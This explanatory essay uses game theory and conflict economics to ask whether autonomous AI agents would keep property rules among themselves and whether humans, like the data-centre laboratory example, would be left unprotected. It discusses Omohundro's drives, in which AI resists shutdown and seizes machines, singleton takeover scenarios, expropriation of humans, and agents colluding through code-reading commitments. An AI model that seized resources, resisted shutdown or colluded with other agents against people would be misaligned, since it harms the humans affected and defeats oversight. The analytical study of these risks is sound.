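# Whether Autonomous AI Agents Would Build Their Own Property Rules and Enforcement, and What This Would Mean for Humans

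## The question and the terms it needs

An autonomous economic agent, or agent for short, is an AI system that pursues goals over time by holding resources, trading and making agreements, without a human approving each step. If many agents compete for the same computing power, energy and money, each stands to lose from widespread theft. Economists, lawyers, philosophers and AI researchers have therefore asked whether agents would come to respect property rights without a human state to enforce them, and what that would mean for human property.

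Suppose two firms, each run by an AI agent, rent space in the same data centre. Either agent can break into the program that allocates computing time and run its own jobs on the other's machines. No court can stop them, because seizing the machines takes seconds and both agents can move copies of themselves abroad before a judge has read the complaint. A laboratory run by humans also rents a small part of the building, but it cannot break into any of the systems.

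Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish three questions about this building. Would the two agents leave each other's machines alone? If so, would they be following the tenancy contract that human lawyers drew up, or their own scheme, such as alternating nights? Would the laboratory keep its machines?

Answering one question does not settle the others. The two agents might keep strictly to a private timetable while both take the laboratory's machines without permission. They might keep every clause of the human contract, because both already know it, but apply it only to tenants that can retaliate. Or they might replace the contract with a new rule that happens to cover anyone with a job running, including the laboratory. The protected order of a system of rules is the set of parties whose property and safety it protects. An outsider is a party that the order affects but does not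 protect. Expropriation means taking property without consent or compensation. In the first two outcomes, the agents have a working order and the laboratory is an outsider to it.

### Property rules and who enforces them

A property rule is a shared expectation about who may use a resource, together with the consequences for those who ignore it. It doesn't have to be written into law. A 2006 post on Econlib, an economics website, gives the example of someone who puts a book bag on a chair in a crowded cafeteria, goes to get food, and expects to find the seat still free. A written law can also differ from the rule people actually follow. In the same post's example, a driver going 5 miles an hour over the limit on a motorway where everyone goes 15 over would be shocked to get a ticket.

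What happens to the person who moves the bag depends on who responds. In the data centre, the victim could lock the intruder out or seize machines back, but only if it is strong enough. Under community enforcement, many members of a group punish the rule-breaker, including members it did not harm. For example, every other firm that trades with the thief might stop. This requires that the other firms learn of the theft and have some reason to give up that trade. Third-party enforcement comes from someone outside the dispute, such as a court or a landlord who controls the power supply. The third party has to be able to overpower either side, which leaves the question of what stops it from robbing both.

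The two agents have no court to turn to, so they must rely on the other two methods or create a third party of their own. Either way, any rule must be self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it because breaking it would leave that party worse off, given how the others respond. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, provides a way to check when a rule is self-enforcing.

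### When leaving things alone pays

This example uses invented numbers for one day in the data centre. If both agents leave each other's machines alone, each earns 3. If only one seizes the other's machines, it earns 5 and its victim earns 0. If both seize, jobs crash, both devote a lot of resources to guarding, and each earns 1.

| | B leaves A's machines alone | B seizes A's machines |
|---|---|---|
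| **A leaves B's machines alone** | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 0, B earns 5 |
| **A seizes B's machines** | A earns 5, B earns 0 | A earns 1, B earns 1 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by seizing: 5 instead of 3 if B is peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if B seizes. The same is true for B, so both seize and end with 1, although both could have had 3 by staying peaceful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and mutual seizure is its only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone.

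Restraint can become the better choice in a repeated game, where the same parties meet every day and can respond to what happened before. Suppose each agent leaves the other's machines alone until the first theft, then seizes them every day from then on. Whether this plan holds depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff one period later is worth today. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff of 3 tomorrow is worth 2.7 now, and the 3 a day from lasting restraint adds up to 30. An agent that steals today gets 5 at once and then 1 a day, which adds up to 14, so it does better by leaving the machines alone. With a discount factor of 0.3, restraint is worth about 4.3 and theft about 5.4, so the rule breaks down.

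If d is the discount factor, restraint is at least as good as theft when 3/(1 − d) is at least 5 + d/(1 − d), which simplifies to d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half. The numerator is the extra gain from a single theft, and the denominator is the gap between stealing unopposed and living in permanent conflict. The threshold rises when theft is more rewarding and falls when conflict is more painful.

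The discount factor depends on both an agent's patience and its chance of being replaced. An agent that values tomorrow almost as much as today, but has a 60% chance that its operator will replace it overnight with a system pursuing other goals, should count tomorrow at about 0.4. With these numbers, it steals. The plan also fails if both agents know which day is the last. Neither has anything to fear on that day, so both seize. Good conduct on the day before then brings no benefit, so both seize on that day too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day.

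Repetition makes a property rule possible but not certain. Two agents that each expect the other to seize every day are also in a Nash equilibrium. Many different rules would also be equilibria once in place, such as half the machines each, alternating nights, first come first served, or the old tenancy contract. The agents need a focal point, an option that each chooses because it expects the others to choose it. The contract is an obvious candidate even with no judge to enforce it, because both agents have read it, and this is the main reason to think that agents might go on using human law.

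In the same calculation, the laboratory cannot seize anything back, so an agent that takes its machines gains a little every day and never suffers a loss from retaliation. No discount factor, however close to 1, makes restraint worthwhile. The laboratory is safe only if somebody else punishes thefts from it, if the agents want something from it that they cannot take, or if they care about it for its own sake. Most of the disagreement over human property is about whether any of these conditions would hold.

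### More than one agent of comparable power

All of this assumes at least two agents that can hurt each other. If one agent can take everything at no risk, it needs no rules. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a world with a single decision-making agency at the top a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, he allows that a good one might deliberately maintain a variety of societies inside itself. But property in such a world would exist only as the singleton's policy, which it could change.

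Counting agents requires a definition of a single agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, offer one in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They count as a single AI any amount of machinery "that does not seriously compete with itself as it grows". On that definition, a million copies of one model are one agent if they work toward the same end, but may not be if they work for rival owners. The definition suits the present question well because property rules matter only where interests conflict.

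Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the condition will hold, but they consider this hard to predict. A breakthrough might let one AI dominate its competitors. Several AIs might instead build a joint successor to pursue a combination of their goals, or fuse their minds to avoid losses from competing. The last two routes begin with many agents, so the condition could hold for a while, until the agents settled their claims on each other by merging.

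In *The case for AI property rights*, a blog essay last edited in January 2026, Guive Assadi thinks a sudden leap by one AI is unlikely. He uses a growth model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is above 1, improvement keeps accelerating, producing an explosion, whereas below 1 it slows down. Assadi gives about even odds that r has been above 1 for AI in recent history. He lowers the chance of an explosion to 5–10% because the stock of chips would be fixed during such a burst and the AI would have to produce all its own data. He calls the underlying estimates extremely noisy, and the reduction to 5–10% is a personal judgement. Even without an explosion, one developer could slowly pull ahead, so there is no guarantee of rivals of similar strength.

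*The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper entirely about the number of superintelligences, suggests that several would be safer for humanity than one because humans would be less likely to lose their power. That may be right, but it is a claim about protection, and the example of the laboratory in a building with two strong tenants shows why it needs a separate argument.

### How the debate developed

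The computer scientist Steve Omohundro came to the subject of property through machine design. In a September 2007 talk, published as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, he argued that a system that keeps improving itself will come to behave like the rational agent of economics textbooks, because any other pattern of choice wastes resources. Whatever its goal, the system needs space, time, matter and usable energy, and having more of them nearly always helps. From this he derived four "drives" toward efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. By "drive" he meant a tendency that operates unless the system's goals explicitly counteract it.

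Omohundro set out the case for a research audience in *The Basic AI Drives*, published in a conference volume in February 2008. His opening example is a robot built to play chess. Without special precautions, he argued, it would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, though nobody programmed it to do any of this. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he listed the ways such a system would obtain what others hold: "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder".

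Omohundro's argument implies that a system that needs resources would try to keep them as well as acquire them, though readers usually take only the point about acquisition from him. In the 2007 talk he expected such systems to want "a sort of constitutional protection for personal property rights". He also described how a weak system might hold off a strong one without any law, using what he called energy encryption. It could scramble its store of energy so that only it could unscramble it, and throw away the key if attacked. The attacker would gain nothing by conquest and would do better to trade. The idea is ingenious but quite speculative, and even if it worked it would not protect land or raw materials, which a conqueror can use without a key. Omohundro said that the balance between attack and defence among such systems was only beginning to be understood.

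By February 2009 he had a more general version. In the abstract of a talk, *Creating a Cooperative Future*, he imagined rivals making their own structure so complicated that opponents must waste resources keeping track of it, which he called "Mutually Assured Distraction". Because this drains every side, each has a reason to prefer peaceful coexistence. He thought some weaker entities could also survive, because setting a hard problem takes less effort than solving one. This rests on P ≠ NP, a conjecture in computer science that most specialists believe and nobody has proved. The abstract does not say how weak an entity could be and still set problems that a much stronger one finds hard. In 2013 he advised people to build systems with cooperative goals and to create a legal and enforcement structure for them, modelled on the human one, and this advice did not depend on his earlier argument.

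*What power seeking theorems do not show*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, challenges the claim that power is useful to agents with almost any goal. Thorstad is responding to arguments that AI systems will seek power over humans and will be hard to align with human aims. But the property question arises as soon as some capable agents have uses for the same machines, whether or not nearly all possible agents would.

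In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky held a long online debate, since collected in a book, on whether AI systems could improve themselves very quickly. They were in effect arguing over the scope condition, because very fast self-improvement favours a single winner. In October 2009 Hanson attended a workshop where about two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. Hanson (2009) disagreed in *Prefer Law to Values*, arguing that it matters more that robots and humans share the same law.

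Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has a chapter on worlds with many AIs, which it calls "multipolar scenarios". *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary that Katja Grace wrote in January 2015, covers the first part of the chapter. Analysing such a world requires knowing how the agents interact, which the single-AI case does not. With cheap substitutes for human workers, little regulation and strong protection of property, wages fall to about the price of the substitute, perhaps below what a human needs to live. Owners of capital receive all the income, and humans who own some become very rich. Bostrom assumes strong property protection in order to work out what would follow for wages and wealth. Whether agents would supply that protection, and to whom, is a prior question.

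The dispute revived in 2025 and 2026, with the positions more sharply defined. Assadi holds that expropriating humans would endanger the agents' own property, even once humans have become pure rentiers, people who live on income from property rather than from work. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the general idea by saying that AIs could respect one another's property and still take ours. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, published in the *Virginia Law Review* in June 2026, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) model humans and AIs as players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best move under present law is to disempower or destroy the other permanently. They propose to change the game by giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and bring claims for damage. Assadi, who knew the paper before the journal published it, supports a similar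 reform but objects that theirs assumes AIs will want to buy human labour.

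## Theories of how agents could keep property rules without a state

In the data-centre example, two agents that steal from each other every day earn 1 each. The lower that figure is, the easier it is for them to sustain restraint. The 1 was arbitrary, but economists who study conflict derive such figures from models in which nobody enforces property and each party divides its resources between producing things and fighting over them.

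### What it costs to have no rules

The economist Jack Hirshleifer, who did much to found this field, defines anarchy in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. His examples include gang warfare in Chicago under Prohibition and male elephant seals fighting over females. He insists that anarchy can settle into a steady pattern, rather than chaos, in which each party fights exactly as much as serves its interests.

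How much an agent gets by fighting depends on the contest function, a formula that turns fighting effort into a chance of winning or a share of the spoils. In the most common version, an agent's share is its own effort raised to a power m, divided by the sum of all agents' efforts, each raised to the same power. Hirshleifer calls m the decisiveness of conflict because it measures how much an advantage in effort matters. An agent that puts in twice its rival's effort takes about 59% of the spoils if m is 0.5, two thirds if m is 1, and eight ninths if m is 3.

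Suppose that N identical agents each have R units of computing power to split between productive work and fighting. Everything they produce goes into a common pool, which they divide by the contest function. If agent i puts Fᵢ into fighting, it receives

Fᵢᵐ / (F₁ᵐ + … + F_Nᵐ) × [(R − F₁) + … + (R − F_N)].

Moving one more unit into fighting raises the agent's share of the pool but makes the pool one unit smaller. When all agents choose the same effort F, the extra unit raises the agent's share by m(N − 1)/(N²F) of a pool worth N(R − F). It costs the agent 1/N, which is its share of the unit it no longer produces. The two balance when

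F = m(N − 1)R / (1 + m(N − 1)).

For two agents this reduces to mR/(m + 1), which Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007) derive in their survey, *Economics of Conflict*. With m = 1, two agents spend half of their resources on fighting, and ten agents spend nine tenths. The table gives the percentage for other cases.

| Decisiveness (m) | 2 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 47% | 91% |
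| 0.5 | 33% | 82% | 98% |
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 2 | 67% | 95% | 99.5% |

The waste grows with the number of agents because an agent in a group of ten keeps only a tenth of what it produces, while fighting gets it part of what the other nine produce. The fighting leaves the shares equal but makes the pool much smaller.

These figures probably overstate the losses. The example assumes that an agent's output is as easy to seize as to defend, but Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that defenders usually have an advantage. Omohundro's scrambled energy store would be an extreme case. The outcome also depends on the form of the contest function. With the one used here, complete disarmament can't be an equilibrium, because an agent with even the smallest weapon could take everything if all the others were unarmed. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) analyses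 a version in which winning depends on the difference between the two forces instead of their ratio, and finds that the outcome can be peace, submission, insurgency or war. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimate of any contest function, even for human wars, so nobody can say which value of m would apply to software agents.

Hirshleifer sets two conditions for anarchy to last. Returns to fighting must diminish strongly, so m must be low enough, and incomes must stay above the minimum that a party needs to survive. In the worked example, each agent ends up with R/(1 + m(N − 1)). If R is 100, m is 1, and an agent needs 15 to pay for its electricity, six agents can survive on about 17 each, but seven would get only about 14. If m is high, an agent that pulls slightly ahead takes most of the pool and can use its winnings in the next fight. Anarchy then gives way to a hierarchy,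 or to what Hirshleifer calls amorphy, in which nobody holds on to resources, as with fish in the open sea that eat what they find and defend no territory.

Being poor is not much of a handicap in the basic model. Suppose two agents have 120 and 80 units and m = 1. Both put 50 into fighting, so they split the remaining 100 units of output evenly. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. The poorer side has less to lose by giving up production, and the result holds here as long as the poorer agent has more than a third of what the richer one has. Low productivity can even be an advantage. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, finds that, other things being equal, a party has more power when its resources are less valuable in production. Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, works through a simple version of the model. In that version, when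 m is 1, an agent four times as productive as its rival would put half as much into fighting and end up with a third of the output.

This result may not favour humans facing more productive agents, because the model gives both sides equally effective weapons. The laboratory in the data centre, for example, cannot break into the other systems however much it spends. Skaperdas also warns that the result weakens, and more resources usually bring more power, when the parties dislike risk or produce different goods that each side needs.

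Agents can bear most of these costs without fighting. Suppose two agents contest 100 units, m is 1, and open conflict would destroy 20 units. Skaperdas shows that both do better if they divide the 100 units in proportion to their chances of winning. But each still arms before bargaining to improve its chances. In his model, they arm more when they expect to settle (25 units each) than when they expect to fight (20 each), because settling leaves all 100 units to divide. After paying for arms, each has 25 units under the settlement, compared with an expected 20 from fighting.

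Parties arm less when they divide things by a rule that gives less weight to who would win a fight. Skaperdas therefore thinks that norms against threats can have real effects even with no authority above the parties. A property rule gives no weight at all to who would win. If both agents knew that each would get 50 whatever its weapons, neither would need to spend anything on weapons, and each would keep the full 50. But an agent that disarms must be sure that the other will stick to the split.

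### Punishment by the victim and by everyone else

The two agents in the data centre meet every day, so a discount factor of 0.5 is enough to deter theft between them. In a large population, a thief may not meet its victim again for a long time.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and only the victim punishes, by stealing from the thief whenever they meet again. The thief gains 2 immediately, by earning 5 instead of 3. It then loses 2 at each later meeting with the victim, by earning 1 instead of 3. If the pair meets in a fraction q of all rounds, the thief's expected future loss is 2q × 0.9/(1 − 0.9), or 18q. The threat therefore deters theft only if q is at least one ninth. If agents pair off at random, the rule works only in populations of ten or fewer. More patient agents can sustain a larger group, but a discount factor of 0.99 only raises the limit to a hundred.

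Shared records remove the limit. If every future partner knows about the theft and responds as the victim would, the thief loses 18 however large the population is, and the required discount factor returns to 0.5. But the news has to reach future partners in fewer than seven rounds. Otherwise, a thief that can rob a new partner every round until then gains more than it later loses.

Permanent exclusion is a harsh penalty for what may have been a mistake. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) proves that a large community can stay honest if each cheat accepts one round of punishment from its next partner and is then forgiven. In the data-centre example, a thief would gain 2 today and lose 3 tomorrow, when it must leave its next partner's machines alone while that partner robs it. This deters theft if the discount factor is at least two thirds.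 The milder rule requires more patient agents than permanent exclusion does, but it lets an agent that stole because of a software fault rejoin the group.

In this game, an agent has a reason to punish a theft that did not harm it, because robbing the thief is profitable. Where punishing leaves the punisher worse off, as a boycott does, Milgrom and colleagues rely on a different incentive, in which the community treats anyone who fails to punish an offender as an offender too, including those who fail to punish a non-punisher.

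None of this works if the agents are strangers who know nothing about each other. Milgrom and colleagues prove that if no two traders ever meet twice, and nobody can learn how a partner behaved before, then everyone cheats at every opportunity. They mention work by the economist Michihiro Kandori showing that honest codes of conduct can exist without such information when traders meet in other patterns. Kandori called those codes "brittle" because a small disturbance can end honest trade.

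### A record-keeper without force

Following what every other trader does would take each trader a lot of effort, so Milgrom and colleagues ask how little information a community needs. Their model, inspired by medieval merchants' courts, includes a judge who keeps records and hears complaints but cannot make anyone pay.

In each round of trade, a trader can first pay a fee to ask the judge whether its partner has any unpaid judgments. The two then trade, and each can be honest or cheat. A cheated trader that paid the fee can bring a complaint, at a further cost, and the judge awards damages if the complaint is valid. If the cheat refuses to pay, the judge records the unpaid judgment, and from then on nobody trades honestly with the cheat.

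For this to work, the damages must fall within a certain range. They have to be large enough to cancel the gain from cheating, and large enough that the victim finds it worth complaining, since otherwise the judge never hears about the offence. But if paying them would cost the cheat more than all its future honest trade is worth, it will walk away, and victims who expect that will stop complaining. In symbols, let an honest trade earn 1, a successful cheat earn α, the query fee be Q, the discount factor be δ, and f(x) be what it costs the cheat to hand over x. With damages J and a complaint cost C, the system holds if

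(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ the larger of α − 1 and f(C).

The left side is the value of staying in the market. Milgrom and colleagues show that the range can exist even under quite unfavourable conditions. In one of their examples, cheating earns seven times as much as an honest trade, the query fee takes a third of the honest profit, complaining costs three times that profit, and half of any payment is lost in transfer. The system still holds at a discount factor of 0.9. The threat of complaints and damages is enough to keep traders honest, so they normally pay only the query fee.

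A record-keeper for AI agents might be fairly cheap to run, since software can answer queries at almost no cost. Identity could be a bigger problem. In the model, a trader with no unpaid judgments counts as honest, so an agent that can return under a new name never has to pay. The community would have to make newcomers post a deposit or accept worse terms at first, and both would burden honest newcomers too.

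The judge could also take bribes or threaten to blacken an honest trader's name. Milgrom and colleagues point out that the judge's position is valuable and depends on a reputation for honesty. They show that the system survives some threats of this kind, but they don't claim to cover every form of bribery and extortion. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, find that public authorities enforced contracts at the fairs that inspired the model. This weakens the model as an account of medieval trade, but the conditions for the system to hold are mathematical and don't depend on that history.

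### Agreeing on what counts as theft

The discussion so far has assumed that agents agree on what counts as theft. But if one agent's job runs ten minutes past its slot, or an agent uses machines that another reserved and left idle, some agents will call this theft and others won't. If each punishes according to its own opinion, a potential thief cannot tell which acts will be punished, and agents who punish may look like aggressors.

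Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Weingast addressed this problem in their 2012 article *What Is Law?*. According to a review by the International Center for Law & Economics, they argue that legal order doesn't need a central enforcer, because individuals can sustain it by jointly punishing violators as long as a shared institution coordinates them.

The model has one seller and two buyers. In an example with invented numbers, the seller is an agent that supplies computing time to agents A and B every round. Each buyer pays 6 in advance for a delivery that, if good, is worth 10 to the buyer and costs the seller 3. Occasionally the seller can save the 3 by giving one buyer nothing useful. At a discount factor of 0.9, a one-round boycott by the cheated buyer costs the seller 2.7, which is less than it saves by cheating. A one-round boycott by both buyers costs it 5.4, which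 would deter it.

But if the seller cheats buyer A, buyer B loses nothing and may be unable to judge A's complaint, because whether a delivery is useless to A can depend on details of A's business. Hadfield and Weingast add an institution that publicly announces which acts are wrongful but has no power to punish. When it condemns an act by the seller, both buyers boycott the seller, even if they privately disagree with the judgment. Hadfield and Weingast call the institution's system of reasoning a common logic, and their examples include English common law and the customs of a village as its elders state them.

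B has a selfish reason to join the boycott. If B keeps buying, A and the seller conclude that B no longer finds the rulings worth defending. Nobody then expects another joint boycott, so the seller can cheat B too. B therefore gives up one round of purchases to protect itself in later rounds.

An agent such as B may help to uphold rules even if they ignore most of its grievances. If an undeterred seller would cheat B one round in five, B's profit averages 2 a round, so joining a boycott costs it 2. Preventing all the cheating would earn B another 2 in every later round, or 18 in total. If B is sure that A will join too, B therefore gains from taking part as long as the rulings condemn at least one in nine of the acts it considers cheating.

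Hadfield and Weingast derive several familiar features of law from the need to keep punishers willing to take part, without assuming that anyone values fairness. Rules must be general and stable enough for each party to predict how they will apply to its own future disputes. The process must be open, so that parties with unusual needs can have them considered. The reasoning should not depend on who is doing it, and somebody must give a final answer when the rules are unclear.

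The same reasoning limits who gets protection. Hadfield and Weingast consider a third buyer, C, whose boycott isn't needed because A and B can deter the seller by themselves, so the rules don't have to cover C. If A and B belong to an elite and C is a peasant, an order can be stable even if it condemns cheating only when the victim is one of the elite. If C's help becomes necessary, for example because the seller might be able to sell to any two of the three in the next round, the rules have to serve C as well.

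An order must serve those whose help it needs to punish offenders, but it can leave out everyone else. If the two agents in the data centre can ruin a thief by themselves, their rules can ignore the laboratory. If a boycott only works when the laboratory joins, perhaps because it is one of the few customers for a thief's services, the rules must condemn at least some thefts from it. Even then, the laboratory's protection could be quite weak, as the one-in-nine figure suggests. Hadfield and Weingast prove only that such an order can exist and leave open how one would start.

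### Respect for whoever was there first

Some property rules need neither records nor a judge. In the 1970s the biologist John Maynard Smith and his colleagues used the hawk-dove game to explain why animals often settle disputes without a fight. In the game, two animals want the same resource. A hawk fights for it, and a dove gives way to a hawk or shares with another dove. If the resource is worth 4 points and an injured animal loses 10 points, two hawks average −3 each, because each is equally likely to win or get hurt. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 4 and the dove gets 0. Two doves get 2 each on average.

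A third strategy, called bourgeois, is to fight if you were there first and give way if you were not. If every animal plays it, each is the owner half the time and averages 2, with no injuries. A hawk in that population takes 4 when it is the owner but has to fight when it is the intruder, so it averages 0.5. A dove averages 1, because as owner it shares what it could have kept. Both do worse than the bourgeois animals, so the convention is stable even if no two animals ever meet twice.

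In *The evolution of private property* (2007), the economist Herbert Gintis builds on this game to explain the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it. He treats the effect as a form of respect for property that arises without third-party enforcement, and notes that many species recognise the claim of whoever already holds a territory. One of his examples, reported in Econlib (2013), is a butterfly in woods near Oxford whose territories are patches of sunlight.

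People can arrive at the same convention. In *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property*, DeScioli and Wilson (2011) had participants control characters competing for resources in a virtual world. When the resources lay in clusters, the character that arrived first was more likely to win a fight. When the resources were spread out evenly and damaging fights were rare, no such convention appeared. This fits the idea that ownership conventions emerge where resources are worth fighting over.

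AI agents could use the same rule, because they could settle most disputes over machines by checking a log of who started a job first. But the rule works only if the loss from an injury is greater than the value of the resource. If the loss were only 2, two hawks would average 1 each and an intruder that gave way would get nothing, so intruders would fight. An owner that cannot hurt an intruder, like the laboratory, gets no protection from having been there first. The opposite convention, in which the owner always gives way to the newcomer, is also stable in this simple game.

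Possession also covers much less than property does. *Possession is nine tenths of the law* (2021) describes possession as a relationship between a person and an asset, which becomes property, a relationship between people, when a community recognises it. A rule based on who currently holds an asset is little help with loans, shares in a company, or land whose owner lives abroad. For those, agents would need something closer to the records and public rulings of the earlier models.

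### Unequal rules and coalitions

The models make it plausible that agents could keep some property rules, but they give much less reason to expect any particular rules. According to a family of results called the folk theorem, patient players in a repeated game can sustain almost any pattern of payoffs in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than it could secure on its own. In the data centre, each agent can secure 1 a day by always seizing. Suppose the rule is that A takes B's machines every second day while B never touches A's. A then averages 4 a day and B averages 1.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, B still does better to accept this than to rebel and get 1 a day for ever, and A has no reason to take more.

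So stable rules can amount to regular tribute. Skaperdas (1992) similarly finds that cooperation is consistent with one party dominating another. The lower a party's income from open conflict, the worse the terms it can be made to accept, and a party that would lose everything in a conflict can be made to accept terms that leave it with nothing. Agents might still settle on equal division, first possession or existing human titles as focal points, but the folk theorem gives no reason to expect these over tribute.

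Agents may also form alliances against others. Suppose two of three equally strong agents join forces and split what they win. If m is 1, they win two thirds of the spoils, so each gets a third, the same as they would have had alone. If m is 2, they win four fifths and each gets 40%, so both gain from the alliance. If m is below 1, each gets less than a third. Skaperdas (2005) reports that in models of three countries, too, the technology of conflict largely determines whether alliances form. Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that forming groups tends to reduce the total amount of fighting. But if managing conflict inside a group takes any resources, a single group containing everyone is generally not the most efficient arrangement. A protected order might therefore stop growing while there are still outsiders.

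In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined people without a state paying protective associations to defend their rights. He concluded that each region would end up with one dominant association, or a federation that acts like one. When clients of different associations quarrel, one association may keep winning, and the loser's clients then switch to it. If each association wins near its own base, people move to the area where their association prevails. If the two are evenly matched, they set up a common court to avoid wasteful battles.

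If AI agents followed this path, they would acquire something like a state of their own. Nozick also argued that the dominant association must protect people who never joined, to compensate them for being forbidden to enforce their own rights. He offered this as a moral duty, and an association that cared only about its paying members would have no reason to honour it. Dominance also might not end the conflict, because, as Skaperdas notes, rivals may fight for control of a territory. Hierarchy can therefore replace anarchy among individuals with anarchy among rulers.

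### When power changes quickly

Patience can favor war, although in the repeated-game argument it favors peace because a patient agent cares about the trade it would lose. In an example from Skaperdas, two states contest 100 units in each of two periods and spend 20 each on arms. If they settle, each nets 30 per period. If they fight in the first period, they destroy 20 units, and each can expect only 20 for that period. But fighting eliminates the loser, and the winner takes all 100 units in the second period without spending on arms, so an even chance of winning is worth 50. Fighting therefore yields 20 + 50δ in total, where δ is the discount factor, and settling yields 30 + 30δ, so war is better whenever δ is above one half.

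The two arguments differ over what happens to the loser. Patience supports property rules among agents that can hurt but not destroy each other, because a thief in the data centre has to go on living with its victim. If one successful attack could delete a rival and all its copies, the attacker, like a conqueror, would not have to live with its victim, and the same patience would make attacking more attractive.

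Rapid changes in relative power make this worse, even for agents that would both prefer to avoid a fight. Suppose A and B share 100 units a day and have a daily discount factor of 0.9. A fight destroys 20 units on the day it happens and permanently eliminates the loser. Today each has an even chance of winning, but A is about to finish an upgrade that will raise its chance to 90% from tomorrow on. If B attacks now, it has an even chance of getting 80 units today and 100 on every later day, which is worth 490. If B waits, the most it can get from tomorrow on is worth about 118, because A would rather fight than concede more. Even if A offers B all 100 units today, waiting is worth only about 206 to B, so B attacks.

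A would gain from preventing this, because a fight today is worth only 490 to A as well, while a lasting equal split would give each of them 500. But B can't trust A's promise to keep sharing equally after its upgrade, because A will then do better by breaking it. Skaperdas, following the political scientist James Fearon, regards this inability to make credible commitments as a very underrated cause of war. It may be the most serious obstacle to stable property rules among AI agents, whose abilities may change within weeks, unless they find a way to bind their own future conduct that human rivals have lacked.

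## Commitments that software can make and people cannot

In the upgrade example, B attacks because A cannot commit to keep sharing once it is stronger. People handle smaller such problems with conditional commitments. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a paper in economic theory, mentions legal contracts, which each side commits to honour if the other does, and sellers' promises to match any competitor's price. If every seller makes that promise, none can win customers by undercutting, and the best price for each is the one a monopolist would charge. The sellers have a reliable agreement, but their customers, who are not part of it, pay more.

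Human commitments usually need a court to enforce them. Software commitments might not need one, because a program's instructions are also text that other programs can read.

### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz built a game on this double role in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and the programs can read each other before they act. In one example, two programmers decide whether to open their disk space to others, a decision with the same structure as the data-centre game.

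Suppose A and B both submit this program: if the other program's text is identical to this one, leave the other agent's machines alone, and otherwise seize them. The texts match, so each agent earns 3. If A submits anything else, the texts differ and B's program seizes A's machines. A then earns 1 if its new program also seizes B's machines and 0 if it doesn't, so A can't gain by switching, and neither can B. This is a program equilibrium, a stable outcome among programs that can read each other's code before they act. It works even if A and B are strangers who interact for only one day.

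The agents must not be able to swap their programs once the programs have been read. If A could permanently hand its machines over to such a program before its upgrade, B could count on an equal split worth 500 to each and would have no reason to gamble on a fight worth 490.

Tennenholtz also proved that programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure by itself against all the others. The shared program specifies each player's part and, if one player submits a different program, how the rest will hold that player to its minimum. Such programs can sustain tribute, as punishment in repeated games can. If A seizes B's machines half the time, B still expects 1.5, and it would get at most 1 by submitting any other program. The laboratory can secure nothing by itself, so programs that leave it with nothing are just as stable.

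The copy-only program is also very fragile. Adding a comment to one copy doesn't change how it runs, but it is enough to make the other copy defect, as Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A list of approved programs would help only with programs that somebody had thought of in advance.

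### Proof instead of identical text

Barasz and colleagues describe a program, FairBot, that looks for a proof instead of comparing texts. FairBot holds back if it can prove from the other program's code that the other will hold back too. Otherwise it seizes. No program can exploit FairBot as long as its logical system proves only true statements, because then FairBot holds back only when the other program does too.

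The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet, since each needs a proof about the other before it will hold back. It follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. Under the theorem, if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, it can prove P. Here, P is the statement that both programs hold back.

1. By the code of A's program, if there is a proof that B holds back, then A holds back. The same is true with the names swapped.
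2. A proof of P would give a proof about each program. So if P is provable, both programs hold back, which means that P is true.
3. The system can carry out steps 1 and 2 itself, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P.
4. Each program finds this proof and holds back.

The argument depends only on what the programs do, so FairBots in different programming languages also cooperate.

Real programs can't search for proofs forever. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studied simple agents that reason about each other this way. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since settled several problems that the 2022 paper left open, with computer-checked proofs.

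Their results show that the default matters a great deal. If two programs seize unless they can prove the other will hold back, they leave each other alone, given a large enough search limit. Two programs that hold back unless they can prove the other will seize rob each other, because the same circular argument now yields a proof of seizure. When a program of one kind meets one of the other, the program that holds back by default gets robbed.

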